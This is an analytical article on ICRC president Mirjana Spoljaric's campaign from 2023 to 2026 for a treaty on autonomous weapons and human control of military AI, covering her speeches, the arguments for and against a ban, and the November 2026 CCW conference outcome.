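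The meeting took place at the Dead Sea in Jordan on 7 December 2026, by which time 133 states had joined. They adopted a Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War. According to Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026), they promised to support independent investigations, protect aid workers and reject dehumanising language. They also affirmed that the military use of AI must remain under human control.

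The states' most demanding promise was to review and adjust their support for parties to a conflict according to how well those parties obey humanitarian law, and to do so "consistently in all conflicts". A government that took this seriously might have to withhold weapons or money from an ally. But the declaration is a political commitment, and each state will decide for itself whether an ally has broken the law badly enough to justify changing its support.

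Some of the governments whose conduct is most in dispute did not join. AsiaOne's *More than 100 states sign declaration to uphold rules of war* (2026) listed Israel and Myanmar among the non-members. UN investigators had just accused Israel of war crimes in Lebanon, which it denies, and a UN court had found that Myanmar's military committed genocide against the Rohingya, which its government also denies. Spoljaric replied that the members represent over 80% of the world's population. That figure gives some indication of how widely governments accept the rules in principle, but less about how they behave, because joining requires little and ICRC's *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026) presents the text as issued on behalf of all members, without each having to ratify it.

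Spoljaric told the conference that its importance would depend on what countries did afterwards, and said that the initiative would continue, according to Ammon News' *World leaders call for stronger commitment to international humanitarian law*.

### Re-election

The Assembly had already given her a second four-year term on 4 February 2026, less than three months after approving the cuts for that year. The ICRC (2026) said the Assembly "unanimously recognized" her exceptional leadership at a complex time and her ability to push through proposals to preserve the organisation's identity and role. The announcement used "unanimously" only for this recognition and gave no count for the secret ballot.

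The endorsement shows that she kept the confidence of her colleagues through three years of cuts. It is weaker evidence that she handled the cuts well, because she chairs the Assembly and it had approved the budgets itself. Her second term runs until the autumn of 2030, and the statutes would allow her a third.

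## How autonomous weapons entered her public agenda, 2023 to 2026

Spoljaric did not mention autonomous weapons in her first statement as president in October 2022, but less than five months later she was asking governments for a treaty on them. She has repeated the request every year since. She proposes the rules the ICRC adopted under Maurer in 2021, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. She added a deadline, joined Guterres in the appeal and, from 2024, spoke more and more about other military uses of AI.

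### Three appeals in 2023

She made the first request in San José, Costa Rica, where Latin American and Caribbean governments met on 23 and 24 February 2023. In her speech, *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference* (Spoljaric Egger, 2023), she asked how civilians and injured soldiers would stay protected if the people using a weapon no longer controlled whom it killed. She wanted the region to commit to negotiating and adopting a binding treaty. Thirty-three states endorsed a communiqué along these lines.

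The audience was sympathetic, and many of the governments in it had worked for the treaty banning nuclear weapons and the Arms Trade Treaty. Spoljaric reminded them that they had also helped to stop the CCW from adopting a weaker standard that would have undermined the ban on cluster munitions. But few of them were developing advanced autonomous weapons, so they gave up little by making a commitment.

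In April she took the same request to Europe, at a conference in Luxembourg organised by the country's defence directorate. She gave the example of loitering weapons, a cross between missiles and drones that circle over an area before they strike. Spoljaric (2023) said that human operators still chose the targets for most of these weapons, but that some armed forces and manufacturers intended to let them strike on their own. A software update might be enough to make the change. She urged European states to prioritise a treaty and said the ICRC did not call for new binding rules "often, or lightly".

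On 5 October 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric set the campaign's deadline in *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, which asked world leaders to open negotiations on a binding instrument and finish them by 2026. Three years can be enough, since the governments that banned anti-personnel mines took 14 months to get from their first conference to a signed treaty. However, those governments didn't wait for the countries that objected.

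### What she would ban

The 2023 appeal calls for international law to prohibit machines with the "power and discretion to take lives without human involvement" and to restrict "all other types of autonomous weapons". A ship's automatic defence against missiles could therefore stay in service. News reports often describe the campaign as an attempt to ban autonomous weapons altogether, an understandable mistake given the prohibition it does seek. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026), for instance, describes the 2023 appeal this way.

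Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, made the same point to reporters in August 2026. He said the ICRC wanted to ban only the two "most unacceptable" categories (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*).

The 2021 position had expressed particular concern about machine learning systems that keep changing after deployment. The appeal went further on this point, calling any control of autonomous weapons by machine learning "an unacceptably dangerous proposition" and describing such programs as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". Taken literally, this would ban any weapon that uses a trained image-recognition model to pick its targets, which is how many engineers would now build an autonomous weapon.

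The description is also imprecise. Developers can freeze a model after training so that it doesn't change in use. Even if nobody can fully explain why it classifies one shape as a tank and another as a tractor, testing can show how often it is wrong under given conditions. Before Spoljaric used the phrase, Maurer had spoken of "machine learning software that writes its own rules" in a speech that the ICRC published. In Vienna in 2024, she objected instead to "opaque" machine learning algorithms, which is easier to defend but still leaves open how much opacity is too much.

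### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Spoljaric gave the Vienna speech at a conference that the Austrian government hosted. She repeated her call for a treaty and warned that the technology could spread to armed groups as well as states. She said some would use it to break the law, so every country had a stake in the rules. She also cited allegations that armies were already using autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that the allegations were hard to verify.

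On 1 June 2024, she addressed the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual meeting of defence ministers and military officers in Singapore. This audience was unlikely to want a treaty, and Spoljaric (2024) began by conceding that the new technologies may offer military advantages. They act faster than people can, and they can attack where communications have failed, which matters in the seas of the Asia-Pacific.

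She then named three developments that worried her. Autonomous weapons were likely to strike a wider range of targets over longer periods, with fewer chances for a person to intervene. AI was speeding up decisions about whom to attack so much that people could no longer follow them properly. Cyber operations were cutting off civilians' water and electricity and obstructing medical services.

Spoljaric repeated the demand for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. For AI that advises commanders, she asked only that human judgement "remain central", and on cyber operations she asked states to work together to protect civilians. The ICRC's proposed treaty would not cover AI that advises commanders, so even complete success on autonomous weapons would leave that concern almost entirely unaddressed. This gap is serious because armies already use AI to help select targets, whereas experts told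 Larson in August 2026 that nobody had confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people.

By the time she spoke to UN consultations on 12 May 2025, half the time until the deadline had passed and negotiations had not begun. The General Assembly had asked for the consultations, which could cover questions that fit poorly into a treaty on the laws of war. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, Spoljaric (2025) asked what would happen if police forces used autonomous weapons or armed groups acquired them. She praised the "rolling text", the draft the CCW's expert group was revising in Geneva, as a sound basis for negotiations. But she said the time left to regulate these weapons before they were widely used was "rapidly shrinking", and encouraged states to seek a way forward in the UN, the CCW "and in other settings".

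### Her case for a treaty

Her humanitarian argument relies heavily on a comparison with landmines. Someone who lays a mine does not choose who will step on it or when, and the world learned the consequences from the injuries mines caused. Spoljaric argued in Luxembourg that a mobile autonomous weapon can be worse in one respect, because its user may not even know where it will strike.

The comparison with mines is sound with respect to the user's ignorance. But mines did much of their harm because they stayed in the ground for decades and could not tell a soldier from a child. A drone whose battery lasts an hour avoids the first problem, and better sensors may reduce the second. The ICRC's proposed limits on duration and area would address some of the remaining danger. That is a reason to restrict many of these weapons, but it doesn't by itself justify banning any.

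The joint appeal added that autonomous weapons could make wars more likely, because leaders who expect to lose fewer soldiers may be more willing to fight. That is plausible, but it also applies to remotely piloted drones and long-range missiles, which Spoljaric does not propose to ban.

Her legal argument is stronger. Before an attack, a commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In a speech in Vienna, Spoljaric asked how anyone could make that judgement without knowing exactly "what, or where or when" the weapon will strike (ICRC, 2024). A commander who sends a weapon to search a large district for several hours has to guess who might be near whatever it finds. The guess is much easier if the weapon searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes. Her argument therefore supports the ICRC's approach of judging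 most weapons by how and where armies use them.

The ethical argument is that handing decisions over life and death to sensors and software is dehumanising, even if the machine makes no mistake. The ICRC can therefore call for a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people without first proving that machines are less accurate than soldiers. This also makes the argument hard to settle with evidence. If tests one day showed that an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers did in the same situation, a government that still refused to use it would be accepting extra civilian deaths for the sake of a principle. Spoljaric has not said in these speeches whether she would accept that, and she may doubt that governments will ever face such a clear choice.

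### The case against a treaty

Spoljaric and the governments that oppose a treaty agree that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. An army that releases a weapon it cannot direct at a military target already breaks that law. These governments argue that if a weapon can be used lawfully, a ban would only take away a tool that might spare civilians or save soldiers' lives.

She replied in Luxembourg that states disagree about what the existing rules require of these weapons, and that a treaty would make this clear. The years of argument in Geneva support her first claim, but governments could also resolve the disagreement by publishing a shared interpretation of the law, and a treaty would settle the matter only for the states that joined. Her argument is strongest for the ban on targeting people, because existing law does not clearly prohibit letting a machine, rather than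 a person, choose which soldier to kill. The ban would therefore need new law, and a government that says existing law is enough is in effect rejecting the ban.

A second objection is that political commitments could protect more people than a strict treaty, because the major military powers might accept and keep modest commitments but ignore the treaty. In February 2023, a week before the Costa Rica conference, the United States launched a nonbinding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries later endorsed. Governments can agree on such a text quickly and revise it as the technology changes.

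Spoljaric answered in Vienna that states had adopted seven new treaties of humanitarian law in three decades, and that these had saved lives even without universal membership by influencing government policy and the choices of arms manufacturers. She is partly right, since the landmine treaty made the weapon disreputable well beyond its own members. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since withdrawn from that treaty because they fear a Russian attack. The ban on blinding lasers has held up better, and the major powers joined it, but they gave up a weapon of limited use. Autonomous weapons are likely to be much more useful, so the landmine treaty is probably the better guide to how a treaty on them would hold up under pressure.

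Even so, the withdrawals are not a reason to prefer nonbinding rules. To leave the landmine treaty, governments had to give formal notice, justify the decision publicly and wait six months, none of which is needed to drop a political declaration.

The problem of verification is harder to answer. If a software update can turn a remotely controlled weapon into an autonomous one, an inspector may not be able to tell which it is by looking at it. Spoljaric cited such updates to show why a treaty is urgent, but they also show how easily a state could cheat. None of her speeches from 2023 to 2025 proposes inspections. Much of humanitarian law relies on evidence from the battlefield instead, but a drone strike may look the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Existing law and political declarations face the same difficulty, but a treaty would require law-abiding armies to give up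 more without knowing whether others are complying.

Military need is also an argument for autonomous weapons. Ukrainian and Russian forces jam each other's radio links, and a drone that can finish its attack without a link obviously appeals to an army under fire. Spoljaric said in Singapore that "perceived military necessity" could not justify throwing out humanitarian considerations. Few governments would say that it could, but humanitarian law has always balanced military need against humanity, and opponents dispute where the balance lies for these weapons. Her answer is most convincing for unpredictable weapons, which a careful commander would not want either, and least convincing for a reliable weapon that attacks enemy soldiers on a battlefield without civilians, where she has to rely mostly on her ethical argument.

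### The renewed appeal of August 2026

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. They said their basic concerns were the same but the risks had grown, and that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people. In 2023 they had called this a moral line that must not be crossed. According to Deccan Chronicle's *UN, Red Cross Step Up Call for Rules on 'Killer Robot' Weapons* (2026), they also said that weapons technology was developing at "record speed" and that the gap between what it could do and what the rules covered had widened.

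The request from the UN and the Red Cross showed how little governments had done. In 2023 the two organizations had wanted a treaty finished by 2026, but The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* now quoted them as saying that "negotiations must begin now".

Gisel told reporters the matter was urgent because armies were already using autonomous weapons, and in a wider range of environments than before, which increased the risk to civilians. The ICRC's proposed restrictions would therefore require more change from armies now than in 2021, when most would have had to change little.

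### November 2026

The CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Four days earlier, Spoljaric had called on states to make sure that the future of warfare "is not handed over to machines". In a video message to the opening session, Guterres asked delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'*, 2026). On the third day, the ICRC issued a statement, *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), warning states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

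About 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding instrument. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a report in the Guardian, named Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the effort. They hoped to finish negotiating within a year, but the United States and Russia resisted binding rules.

The conference ran through the night and decided early on Saturday, 21 November, to give experts two years to draw up an instrument whose legal status is still open. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons "can be forbidden according to international humanitarian law" and which ones states can regulate instead, The New Indian Express reported.

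That sounds like the ICRC's two-tier plan, but it could be weaker. If the experts only list weapons that existing law already forbids, they will not produce the ban Spoljaric wants on autonomous weapons that target people.

The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch found it disappointing. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns against dangerous uses of AI, concluded in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* that "we must take the issue elsewhere".

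These reactions are fair if the decision is judged against the 2023 appeal, whose deadline has passed without negotiations, let alone a treaty. Compared with the CCW's earlier work, the decision is a small advance, because the experts' previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. But any party can still block the text at the end, and the governments most likely to do so have given up very little. Supporters of a treaty now have to decide whether to spend two more years on a process that may produce only a political document, or to start negotiations elsewhere without the main military powers. Spoljaric left the second option open in her 2025 speech.

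Three days after the decision, on 24 November, she and Guterres spoke at a Security Council debate on conflict resolution and new technology. The United States and Russia are permanent members of the Council. Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), and renewed his call for a binding instrument.

Spoljaric told the Council that the world was approaching a point where human lives could increasingly depend on machines' decisions. She argued that technology does not limit its own use in war and that governments must set and enforce the limits, according to *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons* (Deeb, 2026). In October, the ICRC's law blog had published an article with almost the same words in its title, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (ICRC, 2026).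 She warned that if governments delayed, the new capabilities could become widespread and much harder to control.

She also gave the Council a sharper warning about the AI systems that advise commanders than she had given in Singapore, where she said they undermine the quality of decisions. She told the Council that they could generate, on a large scale, targeting decisions that violate humanitarian law. She added that technology companies, like governments, share responsibility for making battlefields safer for civilians. A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind states, so it would affect companies mainly through national laws and limits on what armies could buy.
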